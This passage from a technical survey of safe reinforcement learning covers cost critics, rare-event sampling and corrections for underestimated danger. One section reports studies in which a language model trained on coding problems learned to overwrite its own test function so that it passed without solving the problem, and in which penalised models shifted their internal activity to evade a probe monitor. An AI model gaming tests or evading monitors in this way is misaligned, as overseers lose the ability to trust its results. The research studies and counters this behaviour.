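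Lipton and colleagues prove that the method reduces average reward by at most λε if rewards per step lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. With λ = 5 and ε = 0.01, for example, the agent loses an average of at most 0.05 per step. The proof assumes that F is accurate and subtracts nothing outside the danger zone, which an uncorrected model wouldn't satisfy. A second theorem allows for classification errors and shows that their effect shrinks as the number of samples grows. It relies on a standard bound for examples drawn from the same distribution as the states the agent meets, but half-and-half batches come from a different distribution.

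In the experiments, an ordinary deep Q-network (an algorithm that learns action values with a neural network) kept returning to catastrophes on simple tasks for as long as it trained. Agents with the fear model learned to avoid them indefinitely. On the Atari game Asteroids, the fear model led to higher scores and fewer lost lives. The fear radius had to be large enough for the model to flag danger while the agent could still avoid the catastrophe.

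### Penalising or screening flagged answers in language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning face a similar choice. Some answers earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. If a monitor flags such an answer, the developer can penalise it or screen it out (leave it out of the update). In December 2025 Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda compared the two in *Steering RL Training*.

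The experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, trained on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The model could define its own version of the function that tested its code, and so pass without solving the problem. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates 16 answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It doesn't train a value function, so the experiments show how the model behaves after training, but not whether either treatment gives a more accurate estimate of danger.

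The penalty equalled the reward for a correct answer, and each method had three training runs. Without treatment, the model hacked the tests in about 79% of its answers. When the monitor's labels were perfect, the penalty reduced this to about 0% and screening to 0.9%. Both treatments preserved the model's ability to solve problems. With less accurate monitors, the penalty was still better at preventing hacking, but it reduced coding performance slightly more because it also punished honest answers that the monitor had wrongly flagged. Across all monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

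Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested screening with perfect labels in a larger study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using ten runs and twice as many training steps. Hacking still took over in four of the ten runs, even though screening had removed every hacked answer from the updates.

The label counted an answer as hacked only if it replaced the tests *and* failed to solve the problem. Answers that replaced the tests but were also correct stayed in the data and earned the full reward. The model therefore kept learning to replace the tests, much as the delivery robot, when trained on a log without falls, keeps learning that going fast earns a reward of 10. With a penalty, a flagged hack instead loses the 3 points it gained for passing and scores the same as a genuine attempt that runs but fails. Whenever another answer in the group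 succeeds, the hack scores below the group average and becomes less likely.

When the monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, penalised models learned to shift that activity so that the probe no longer recognised a hack. Screening prevented this shift completely, though some models still hacked in ways that the probe had missed from the start. Screening had no advantage over penalties when the monitor was another language model.

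Wong and colleagues recommend screening for probes on this basis, but results on other tasks were mixed. In a medical chat task, screening combined with a more sensitive threshold and easier problems reduced the rate at which the model agreed with a patient's wrong diagnosis by 22 percentage points. In a biography-writing task, where the hack was to invent facts, screening did slightly worse than a penalty.

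They also advise combining screening with a monitor that flags generously, so that it removes most attempts to replace the tests, even those that came with a correct answer. Samples are then discarded more by action and less by outcome. The remaining data does little to encourage the policy to replace the tests, but it would also give a critic hardly any examples of what happens when the policy does so.

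## Gathering unsafe samples as the agent becomes safer

Deleting, balancing and weighting records can only use falls that have already happened, and falls become rarer as the robot learns to avoid them. With fewer violations to learn from, the cost critic's estimates get worse, and the policy that relies on them then becomes less safe. Yang and colleagues call this the "safety paradox". An agent looking for a rare reward doesn't have this problem, because once it finds the reward it collects more of the data it needs.

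*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes this difficulty for self-driving cars. It reports that in perception tasks, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually cope only with ratios below a thousand to one. In the meantime, a policy's risk can fluctuate widely. In the Atari experiments in *Trial without Error* (2017), the probability that an agent would take a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3 after it had mastered Pong.

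### The two theorems behind the paradox

Yang and colleagues work with the constraint decay function F, the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. They consider a Monte Carlo estimate F̂ that averages γ^N over K independent runs from the same state. Let μ be the mean of N and σ its standard deviation. If both are finite in every state from which the policy can reach a violation, then

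E|F̂ − F| / F ≤ |ln γ| × σ/√K + (ln γ)² × σ²/γ^μ

The left side is the expected relative error. The bound grows with μ and σ, and μ obviously grows as violations become rarer. A second theorem concerns σ. It calls a policy safer in a state if its next step is less likely to bring the agent closer to a violation, and it proves that σ is at least as large under the safer policy. The proof needs several assumptions:

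- A continuous measure of distance to a violation exists, and one step can change it only by a limited amount.
- Far from a violation, the time the agent takes to cover the first stretch of that distance is only weakly correlated with the time it takes to cover the rest.
- Both policies can reach a violation from the states in question, and each step brings the agent closer with probability at least 0.5.

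For example, suppose a robot on a random walk starts ten steps from a ledge, and at each step moves towards it with probability p and away from it otherwise. The average time to reach the ledge is 10/(2p − 1), and the variance is 10 × 4p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)³. The paper's appendix mistakenly squares the distance in the variance, but the direction of its result is right. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the average time from 12.5 steps to 50 and the standard deviation from 2.7 to 35. At γ = 0.99, the typical relative error of an estimate from a single run rises from 2.6% to 27%.

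### How far the theorems reach

The paradox occurs in that example, but the theorems prove less than its name suggests. They concern an upper bound on the error, and that bound can rise while the error stays the same.

This bound is also very loose. Its last term doesn't contain K, so it stays the same however many runs the agent records. The term comes from a step in the proof that replaces the average of γ^N with γ^μ. For the patrol robot, which has a 0.001 chance of a contact at every step, the last term is about 2.3 million, whereas the actual relative error is typically 22% after 100 runs and 2.2% after 10,000.

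The paradox is weaker when the error is calculated directly. If the patrol robot becomes ten times safer, the relative error from a given number of runs grows by a factor of 3.2, but the absolute error shrinks to about a third because the danger is so much smaller. Which error matters depends on how the designer uses the estimate. Yang and colleagues compare theirs with a fixed threshold of 0.1, so the absolute error is the relevant one.

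The assumptions also exclude the policies a designer most wants. A finite average time to violation means that a violation is certain sooner or later, which isn't true of a delivery robot that usually finishes its route unharmed. The agent is also assumed to move closer to danger on at least half its steps, but a good policy steers away from danger. The variance proof has a gap too, because it changes the action in one state and treats the time to violation from neighbouring states as unchanged, which fails if the agent can return to the first state.

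Most cost critics use temporal-difference learning. Yang and colleagues argue that their result also applies to this method because the variance of N passes into the target. I expect the effect to be weaker, since the target contains an estimate for the next state, which already averages over many possible futures.

*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) gives a reason to doubt the extension. It confirms that Monte Carlo often needs a number of runs proportional to 1/u to estimate an event's probability u. It also studies a version of temporal-difference learning that solves for all the state values at once. In problems where Monte Carlo's relative variance grows exponentially with the number of states n, the variance of this method grows no faster than n³.

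The gain comes when a rare event is a chain of fairly common steps. Suppose a fall requires four slips in a row, each with probability 0.1, so that the danger is 0.0001. A thousand observations of each slip, 4,000 in all, estimate the danger to within about 19%. Monte Carlo would need about 275,000 runs for the same accuracy. But Cheng and Weare assume the data include starts from every state. A run from the beginning reaches the fourth slip only once in 1,000 attempts, so someone has to put the robot there on purpose. There is also no gain if a single rare event causes the fall, because that event can't be split into more common steps.

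So the loop is a risk but not inevitable. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which describes the algorithm that Yang and colleagues build on, reports exactly zero violations on low-dimensional tasks without any special source of unsafe data.

### A second policy that violates on purpose

Yang and colleagues' remedy, feasible dual policy iteration, trains two policies together. The primal policy is the one the designer wants to use. The dual policy learns to break the safety rule while behaving much like the primal one. Each round of training goes as follows:

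1. The primal policy takes one step, and the agent stores the result in the replay buffer.
2. The algorithm checks what share of recent steps the primal cost critic rates as safe, meaning an estimate of at most 0.1. If the running average is above 0.95, the dual policy takes the next step. Otherwise the primal policy takes it.
3. Two cost critics update, one for each policy. Samples that came from the other policy carry an importance weight.
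4. The primal policy updates. It maximises reward where its critic's estimate is at most 0.1 and minimises the estimate elsewhere.
5. The dual policy updates to maximise its own predicted danger, subject to a limit on its distance from the primal policy.

Every round adds two steps, whichever policy takes them, so the method uses no more data than competing methods. The trigger for the dual policy depends on the same critic that the policy's data should improve. If the critic wrongly rates everything as safe, the dual policy starts collecting data, as the designer would want. But if the critic wrongly rates everything as dangerous, the dual policy is not used.

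The importance weight for a dual sample is a product over the episode so far. At each step, the algorithm divides the probability that the primal policy would have chosen the action by the probability that the dual policy gave it. If the primal policy is half as likely to choose each of ten actions, the weight is 0.5^10, or about 0.001. The two policies must stay close because such products quickly approach zero. The method limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the probability ratio, to 5 in each direction. Two policies exactly at this limit would shrink a typical weight by a factor of about 150 at every step, so in practice the policies need to be much closer than the limit requires.

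A tabular critic wouldn't need these weights, because it estimates each action's value separately and its target takes the next action from the policy under evaluation. A neural network has to share its capacity among states, so the weights matter because they make it more accurate in the states the primal policy visits.

### What the second policy achieved

The experiments cover 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, eight in navigation and six in walking or swimming under a speed limit, with five seeds each. Without the dual policy, violations made up less than 1% of the replay buffer late in training on nearly every task, which is fewer than three per batch of 256 samples on average. The buffer was large enough to hold a whole training run, so the early violations were still there, but safe samples far outnumbered them. With the dual policy, the share of violations was about ten times higher on most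 tasks.

The table compares the algorithm with and without the dual policy over the last tenth of training. Cost is the average number of violating steps per episode.

| Task | Cost without | Cost with | Return without | Return with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| PointPush | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2,809 | 2,832 |

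Averaged over all 14 tasks, the full method had the lowest cost of the nine algorithms tested, and its return was close to the highest. The PointGoal result is clear, but on PointPush the results varied across seeds by as much as the two versions differed. A standard algorithm with a fixed penalty of 1 also had a slightly lower cost on PointPush, 0.38, with a return of 21.1.

Yang and colleagues tested the critics on four navigation tasks. For each task, they took 100,000 states that the trained policies had visited and compared the critics' estimates with what followed. The errors formed a sharp, symmetric peak at zero with the dual policy and were more spread out without it. This is the most direct evidence that extra violations improve the estimate, but trained policies seldom violate the constraints, so most of those states are safe, and a critic that predicted zero everywhere would also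 produce a tall peak at zero. Error rates for the dangerous states alone would be more informative.

More deliberate violations did not always help. Across eight tasks, cost was measured as a fraction of that incurred by PPO, an unconstrained algorithm. The average cost was 0.003 with the standard trigger of 0.95 and 0.001 with a trigger of 0.9, but it rose to 0.020 with a trigger of 0.5, which made the dual policy act far more often. Doubling the divergence limit to 10 raised the average cost to 0.060, and the return on the CarPush task almost disappeared. Yang and colleagues attributed both failures to data that differed too much from the primal policy's own behaviour.

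An obvious alternative that needs no new violations is to keep replaying old ones from a separate buffer, as Ju and colleagues do. The experiments don't include that comparison. The argument for collecting new violations is that old ones mostly come from a poor early policy, in places the current policy may no longer go, whereas the dual policy enters hazards that the current policy passes close by.

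### The need for a simulator

A method that deliberately causes accidents is hard to defend on a real robot. Yang and colleagues say they designed it for training in a simulator, where violations do no damage and only the final policy has to be safe. For an agent that learns in the real world, they suggest combining it with methods that alternate between learning a model of the environment and finding a safe policy inside that model, so that violations are allowed only in the model.

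Using simulated falls answers the ethical objection but leaves a statistical one. A critic trained on them learns the danger in the simulator, which may differ from the danger in the real world. If the simulated floor has too much grip, a thousand deliberate falls will give a precise but wrong estimate. The problem is worse when the model is learned from data with few accidents. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) generates runs in a learned model and discards those without a violation, so its unsafe samples depend on the model correctly predicting events that the original data may not contain.

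### Making rare events common

With a simulator, an engineer can also change the environment without changing the policy. Suppose a delivery robot meets an icy patch on its route with probability 0.002 and falls 90% of the time when it does. If there is no other danger, the probability of a fall is 0.0018. In ordinary simulation, 499 runs in 500 miss the patch and provide no information about it.

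The engineer can instead put the patch in the robot's way in half the runs and correct for this with importance weights. A run with the patch gets a weight of 0.002/0.5 = 0.004, and a run without it gets 0.998/0.5 = 1.996. The weighted average is still 0.0018, but the variance is about 450 times smaller.

If the rest of the route carries a fall risk of 0.0002, the total danger rises by only a tenth, but the variance reduction drops from 450-fold to about fivefold. The table shows how many runs the engineer needs for a typical error of 10%.

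| Danger away from the patch | Ordinary sampling | Patch in half the runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55,000 | 120 |
| 0.0002 | 50,000 | 10,000 |

The few falls away from the patch now cause almost all the variance, because each has about 500 times the weight of a fall on the patch. Even the best choice here, showing the patch in about 12% of runs, reduces the variance only eightfold. Rare-event sampling is therefore very effective for dangers the engineer already knows about but helps little with others.

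Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, applied this idea to temporal-difference learning. Their rare events, such as a gust of wind or a broken network link, happen whatever the agent does. The simulator raises the probability of such an event from its true value ε to ε̂. The update multiplies the target by ε/ε̂ after a rare event and by (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) after a normal step. The algorithm starts with ε̂ = 0.5 and moves it towards the share of the state's value that the rare event accounts for.

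For the icy patch with some danger elsewhere, the rule shows the patch in 90% of runs. This works perfectly if the critic's estimates of the danger on and off the patch are already correct, because every weighted target is then the same. If the engineer averages raw outcomes instead, the rule is no better than ordinary sampling, because so few runs are left to sample the falls elsewhere.

Frank and colleagues tested the method on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, where a failed link left traffic undelivered at great expense. The algorithm raised the daily probability of a failure from 0.00896 to 0.155, so that each link failed about every 54 days instead of every four years. Its value estimate settled quickly. Ordinary temporal-difference learning reached the same value, but it needed much longer runs and its estimates varied far more.

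The method needs the true value of ε. If the engineer believes the patch turns up with probability 0.001 when the true probability is 0.002, the estimated danger from it will be half what it should be, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake. Frank and colleagues mention learning ε from data but expect this to be difficult in practice.

Later work mostly reduces the need to choose the sampling probabilities by hand or extends the method to new settings. *FIRE* (2022) uses the same weights in Q-learning, which learns action values, to prepare for failures in edge computing. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) treats the probability of a rare event as a value function and changes the environment's transition probabilities so that the event occurs more often. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*,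 Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) learn a sampling distribution that depends on the state. They combine several such distributions because a system can fail in more than one way, as the falls away from the patch illustrate.

### Dense reinforcement learning for testing cars

The largest demonstration is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), in which Feng, Sun and colleagues estimated how often a self-driving car would crash in normal traffic. They trained the surrounding vehicles to make the test harder. Most of the time these vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a learned probability. Importance weights then correct for how much more likely each crash was in the test than in normal traffic.

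Training the surrounding vehicles is also a rare-event problem, because most moments on a road have no bearing on any crash. Dense reinforcement learning removes the steps at which no available manoeuvre would noticeably change the chance of a crash, and joins the remaining steps as if they were consecutive. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of steps. A standard algorithm learned to cause crashes when trained on the remaining steps, but made no progress when trained on all the data.

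On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of the 400-metre tests in trained traffic and in about 1 in 6 million in normal traffic. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. Estimating that rate to within 30% required 190 million tests in normal traffic and about 91,000 in trained traffic. For 25 km trips, it required 1.7 million and 1,800 tests. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one and 117 on the other. They used simplified models of human driving for the track tests, and all the weights depend on such models being accurate.

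In Feng and colleagues' experiments, tests underestimated the crash rate when the surrounding vehicles had collected training data with the policy they were currently learning. If a policy never tries a certain manoeuvre, its data will not include the crashes that manoeuvre would cause. The training reward also favoured low variance, which a policy could appear to achieve by avoiding crashes that were hard to evaluate. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the data with a fixed policy that made a hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time.

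Dense learning discards a great deal of safe data without biasing the result, despite the earlier advice about deletion, for two reasons. First, it removes steps based on their state, regardless of the outcome, so it keeps dangerous moments that ended well. Second, it uses the remaining data to improve a policy, and a step at which every action is equally good contributes nothing to that improvement on average. Liu and Feng's theorem on discarding ordinary data explicitly requires this second condition. A cost critic doesn't meet it, because each safe step lowers its estimate of danger. If an engineer trained a critic only on runs that met the icy patch, it would correctly learn that the patch causes a fall 90% of the time, but it would have no evidence about the rest of the route or about how rarely the patch appears.

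## Why predicted cost comes out too low, and the corrections

A critic can underestimate danger even when it is trained on a log with many falls. An agent minimising cost picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, and that estimate is often the lowest because its error is negative.

### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose the delivery robot can choose between ten routes, each with a true danger of 0.02. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the ten averages

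0.02 − 1.54 × 0.01 ≈ 0.005

because the lowest of ten normal draws falls 1.54 standard deviations below the mean on average. With a limit of d = 0.01, the robot would conclude that its chosen route is acceptable, although all ten break the limit. In general, if each action's error ε_a has a mean of zero, then

E[min over a of (Q_c(s, a) + ε_a)] ≤ min over a of Q_c(s, a)

This minimisation bias is large only when several actions are nearly tied for safest. If nine of the routes had a danger of 0.10, the robot would almost always choose the tenth because it really was the safest, and its estimate of that route's danger would be nearly unbiased.

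Bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states. In Q-learning, a cost-minimising agent uses the target c + γ min Q_c(s′, a′), which contains the lowest estimate for the next state. Suppose an earlier junction also offers ten options, all leading to the choice of routes. With γ = 1, the targets for those options average about 0.005. Fresh errors of the same size then bring the lowest estimate at the junction down to about −0.011, an impossible probability. A critic that can't output negative numbers would end up near zero instead.

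The larger errors that come with off-policy data make this worse, as Wu and colleagues point out.

### How the multiplier changes the bias

Most constrained agents maximise Q_r − λQ_c, so they minimise cost only to the extent that λ tells them to. Suppose the ten routes also have equal true rewards, and the reward estimates have independent errors with standard deviation σ_r. If σ_c is the standard deviation of the cost errors, the average cost error of the chosen route is

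−1.54 × σ_c × λσ_c / √(σ_r² + λ²σ_c²)

With σ_c = 0.01 and σ_r = 1, the robot's estimates would be as follows.

| λ | True danger of the chosen route | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| 95 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.006 |

This is a problem for an algorithm that adjusts λ using the critic's estimate. While the estimate is above 0.01, λ rises, and the rise itself lowers the estimate. When λ reaches about 86, the estimate falls to 0.01 and λ stops rising, although the robot still falls twice as often as the designer allowed.

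In *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested the effect by fixing the multiplier in a task where a simulated one-legged robot must respect a speed limit. The cost estimates were mostly too high at a multiplier of zero and mostly too low at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The formula predicts no bias at zero, but it assumes that reward and cost errors are unrelated. In this task, speed brings both reward and cost, so the critics may overestimate both for the same action.

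### Measured underestimation

Wu and colleagues measured the bias in SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a learned multiplier to the off-policy algorithm SAC. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 test episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. On both tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated cost and the agent often broke the limit.

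*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* reports that two on-policy algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian, also underestimated cost consistently across several environments. PID Lagrangian sets the multiplier from the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and how fast the cost is rising. The comparison used 1,000 episodes for each true value.

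Both papers attribute the underestimated cost to minimisation. This explanation is convincing for SAC-Lagrangian, because its critic estimates the cost of individual actions, its policy is trained to choose actions with low estimates, and the critic's next training target uses the action that the policy chose. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with fixed multipliers also supports it.

The explanation fits the on-policy algorithms less well. In the second paper's own algorithm, the cost network predicts the value of a *state* and learns from the costs that followed in fresh episodes, so its target contains no minimum. The policy update still favours actions whose cost came out low by luck in the latest batch, so its forecast of the next policy's cost will be too low. But the next batch of episodes tests that forecast directly, so the error has less chance to build up.

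Lag is one of two other causes that could produce low estimates in any of these algorithms. Early in training, an agent often becomes more dangerous as it learns to earn reward, and the critic's estimate trails the true danger. If the true danger rises by 0.001 per update and the critic's step size is 0.05, the estimate settles at about 0.02 too low. However, lag should make estimates too high once the policy becomes safer, so it can't explain a bias that stays negative throughout training.

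The other cause is a shortage of violations, which keeps a critic's estimates near zero if they start there. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) found that cost estimates on five navigation tasks were too low early in training, which they attribute to the rarity of cost signals. They call the resulting bias the main bottleneck in such tasks. Wu and colleagues report in a footnote that, early in training on the navigation task PointButton2, even their deliberately raised estimate did not exceed the true cost.

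Training CPO without its cost constraint would help separate these causes. The updates would no longer push the policy towards low cost estimates, so any remaining underestimation would have to come from something else.

### Averaging several critics and adding a margin

Wu and colleagues' correction, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains E cost critics on the same data from different starting weights. It replaces the single estimate with

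Q_UCB(s, a) = mean of the E estimates + k × their standard deviation

If four critics estimate the danger of an action at 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.035, the mean is 0.020 and the standard deviation is 0.009. The agent adds k standard deviations to the mean, so it uses 0.025 with k = 0.5 and 0.039 with k = 2.

The ten-route example shows why this helps. The table gives the average of the lowest estimate when the critics' errors are independent.

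| Estimate used for each route | Average lowest of ten (true danger 0.02) |
|---|---|
| One critic | 0.005 |
| Higher of two critics | 0.013 |
| Mean of four | 0.012 |
| Mean of four, k = 1 | 0.019 |
| Mean of four, k = 2 | 0.024 |

In practice the errors are not independent, because all the critics learn from the same records. If those records contain no falls, all four critics will predict roughly zero. The standard deviation of their predictions will then also be close to zero, so no reasonable k will fix the estimate. This may have happened early on in PointButton2.

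CAL also changes how the agent approaches the limit. It adds a penalty on the squared distance between the estimated cost and d, which amounts to replacing λ in the policy update with

max{0, λ + ρ(Q_UCB − d)}

where ρ is a positive constant and Q_UCB is averaged over states and actions. Suppose λ = 50, ρ = 10 and d = 10. An estimated cost of 12 raises the effective multiplier to 70 at once, and an estimated cost of 7 lowers it to 20. The policy therefore swings less widely around the limit. Wu and colleagues argue that it then collects more data near its final behaviour, so the critics come to agree there and the safety margin shrinks. In their two example tasks, the standard deviation did fall towards zero and the estimate approached the true cost.

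Setting k = 0 led to far more violations, and on PointButton2 and CarButton1 the agent never settled on a policy within the limit. With ρ = 0, performance oscillated severely. When either constant was too high, reward grew more slowly. The number of critics mattered less, although extra critics helped on the hardest of the three tasks tested.

Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy placed bids for 47,244 advertisers and could change only once a week. The constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment. In the fourth week, CAL missed that target in 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% for the best of four rival methods. CAL also brought in more than twice the payments of any rival. Its misses show that a cautious cost estimate doesn't guarantee that the policy meets the constraint.

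### Remembering unsafe states

MICE, the method proposed in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, raises the estimate near places where something has already gone wrong. It keeps a memory of unsafe states visited by the previous policy and gives each new state an extra cost based on its ten nearest neighbours in that memory:

c_I = √(sum over the neighbours of ξ / (distance² + ξ)), with ξ = 0.001

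The extra cost is 3.16 if all ten neighbours are identical to the current state, 0.95 if they are all at a distance of 0.1, and 0.10 if they are all at a distance of 1. MICE then rescales these numbers. The critic's target becomes c + βc_I + γQ_c(s′, a′).

After each update, the algorithm compares the estimate with the discounted cost in recent episodes, and raises the weight β if the estimate was too low or reduces it if it was too high. It also multiplies β by γⁿ after n updates. With γ = 0.99 that factor is 0.0066 after 500 updates, so the extra cost eventually disappears even if the bias remains. The paper's proof that the critic converges to the right value relies on this decay. The proof shows that the correction does no lasting harm, but not that it removes the bias while it is active. The paper also proves a limit on how far an updated policy's cost can exceed d. This limit is lower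 than CPO's by the discounted total of the extra costs, so the difference disappears as β shrinks.

In experiments on eight navigation and running tasks, with six runs each, MICE had fewer violations than the methods it was compared with, at a similar or higher return. Its estimation error approached zero. Taking the higher of two critics' estimates, which reverses TD3's standard remedy to suit costs, reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it. According to the paper, this is because the two networks change slowly and remain correlated. By the arithmetic above, even two fully independent critics would leave some bias.

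The most useful experiment replaced the extra cost in MICE with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants lowered the return, and 5 led to more violations than 3. A constant raises the estimates for all actions equally, so it doesn't help the agent identify the dangerous ones. The benefit of MICE therefore seems to come from where it adds cost.

One drawback of MICE is that its memory must first contain unsafe states, so it can't add cost near a hazard the agent has never met. Where collecting such states is too dangerous, the paper suggests filling the memory from existing records. The time needed to search for neighbours grows in proportion to the size of the memory. The extra cost also depends only on the state, so a robot close to a shelf receives it whether it is moving towards the shelf or away from it.

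### Dropping the lowest quantiles

Li and colleagues' method, COX-Q, uses critics that predict the distribution of future cost. Each critic outputs a set of quantiles, each of which is the cost that a given share of outcomes fall below. The algorithm pools and sorts the quantiles from all the critics, drops the lowest few and trains on the rest. If the pooled values are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 5 and 12, their mean is 2.0. Dropping the two lowest raises the mean to 2.5.

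The designer can easily adjust the correction by choosing how many values to drop, but it does little for a rare, all-or-nothing cost. When the delivery robot goes fast, 98% of outcomes cost 0 and 2% cost 1. A critic with 25 evenly spaced quantiles has its highest at the 98% level, so an exact fit would set every quantile to zero, and the mean would stay at zero however many were dropped. With 100 quantiles, two would equal 1, giving the correct mean of 0.02.

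Li and colleagues found that dropping too many values could suppress learning when costs and rewards were rare, and they dropped none for the navigation tasks. They still pooled the quantiles for those tasks, but trained the policy on a cautious estimate that averages only the worst outcomes. The critic's early estimates were still too low, but its bias converged to zero on all five tasks. The other off-policy methods were either too cautious or unstable.

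Li and colleagues also changed how the agent explores. When the estimated cost is over the limit, COX-Q searches for a direction that both raises reward and lowers cost. It also shortens any exploratory step that would push the estimated cost past d. They acknowledge that this protects the agent only if the cost estimate is roughly right.

Their driving experiments compare several of these methods on the same task. The table shows collisions in 2,000 test drives, with the number of drives that timed out in brackets. ORAC is an earlier method that explores optimistically towards high reward and low cost, and here it used the same type of critic as COX-Q.

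| Scenario | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 194 (2) | 186 (1) | 97 (887) | 99 (0) |
| Intersection | 33 (0) | 23 (1) | 18 (12) | 12 (0) |
| T-junction | 55 (0) | 36 (17) | 28 (86) | 21 (5) |

CAL improved on SAC-Lagrangian in every scenario, though only slightly for overtaking. COX-Q improved on CAL, but it differs from CAL in both its critics and its exploration, so we can't tell from the table which of them helped. COX-Q had more accidents than CAL while learning, about 4,600 compared with 4,000. Each method had only one training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

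### Adjusting the correction from test runs

Because the bias can change sign as λ changes, Zhang and colleagues argue that no fixed correction will suit all of training. Their method trains N cost critics and uses an integer K to choose which of their estimates to average. The target averages the N − K highest estimates when K is positive and the N − |K| lowest when K is negative. With ten critics, K = 3 averages the highest seven and K = −3 the lowest seven.

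They prove that the expected bias rises with K and that, with enough critics, it is negative at the lowest K and positive at the highest. Some value of K in between should therefore bring it close to zero. The proof assumes that all actions have the same true reward and cost, as in the ten-route example.

The algorithm runs the current policy in a test episode and averages the gap between the critics' predictions and the cost that followed. A controller then uses this average to set a new K. In the formula as printed, a positive gap (predictions too high) raises K, which raises the predictions further, unless the controller's constants are negative.

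The method works best when costs are frequent, as they are under a speed limit. Suppose instead that a delivery has a 2% chance of a fall and the critic's estimate is correct. The estimate will look too high in the 98% of test episodes without a fall and far too low in the other 2%. These errors cancel on average, but a controller that reacts to each episode would lower the estimate most of the time.

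Zhang and colleagues also fix the mismatch, described earlier, between a limit for whole episodes and an average over the replay buffer. They store the first state of each episode separately and update λ using only those states. Without this change, the agent stayed far below the limit on the Walker2d task and went far above it on Swimmer, even with the critics' adaptive correction.

With both changes, the version built on SAC kept its average cost within the limit on all nine tasks. It also earned more reward than each of the five on-policy algorithms tested. On Walker2d, for example, it earned a reward of 2,954 at a cost of 77.9, with a limit of 81.9. The best on-policy result was 2,186 at a cost of 79.5.

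### Raising the cost of unfamiliar actions

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, address errors on actions that the replay buffer rarely contains. Their critic learns from the usual temporal-difference error plus an extra term, which raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the buffer. For a table of values, the result is

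Q_c(s, a) = target + α × [π(a|s) / μ(a|s) − 1]

where μ(a|s) is the share of the buffer's records from state s in which the agent took action a, and α sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose the buffer contains nine slow deliveries for every fast one, and the new policy always goes fast. With α = 0.005, the estimate for going fast rises by 0.005 × (10 − 1), from 0.02 to 0.065. The estimate for going slow drops by 0.005, from 0.001 to −0.004. The critic is conservative on average over the actions the policy takes, but it can underestimate the cost of the others. If the policy matches the buffer, the correction is zero.

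The agent also uses the critic to filter actions. It samples up to 100 actions from its policy and carries out the one with the lowest estimated danger, even if none is below the threshold. This brings back the underestimation, because the lowest of 100 noisy estimates is even more likely to be too low than the lowest of ten.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method reduced catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier approaches in simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks. They also prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after each policy update. A stricter safety limit worsens their bound on learning speed.

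Agents that plan with a learned model of the environment have a related problem, because the model may be wrong about where an action leads. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) adds κ × u(s, a) to each predicted cost, where u measures the model's uncertainty. In a small environment, u can be 1/√n after n visits. After each episode, the algorithm raises κ if the real cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below. In large environments it estimates the cost from a single episode, so rare accidents cause the same difficulty as in Zhang and colleagues' method.

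### When the correction goes too far

Ma and colleagues first derived a penalty that guarantees safety with high probability, then found it too cautious to use. For an environment with S states and A actions, and an allowed failure probability of δ, their formula is

u(s, a) = √[(S / 8n) × ln(4SA / δ)]

With 100 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, u is still 1.14 after 100 visits to each state-action pair. If a violation has a cost of 1, the agent would have to treat each ordinary step as worse than a violation. Reducing u to 0.01 would take about 1.3 million visits per pair. Ma and colleagues note that there may be no policy that satisfies the limit under such a penalty, so they use an adjustable κ instead.

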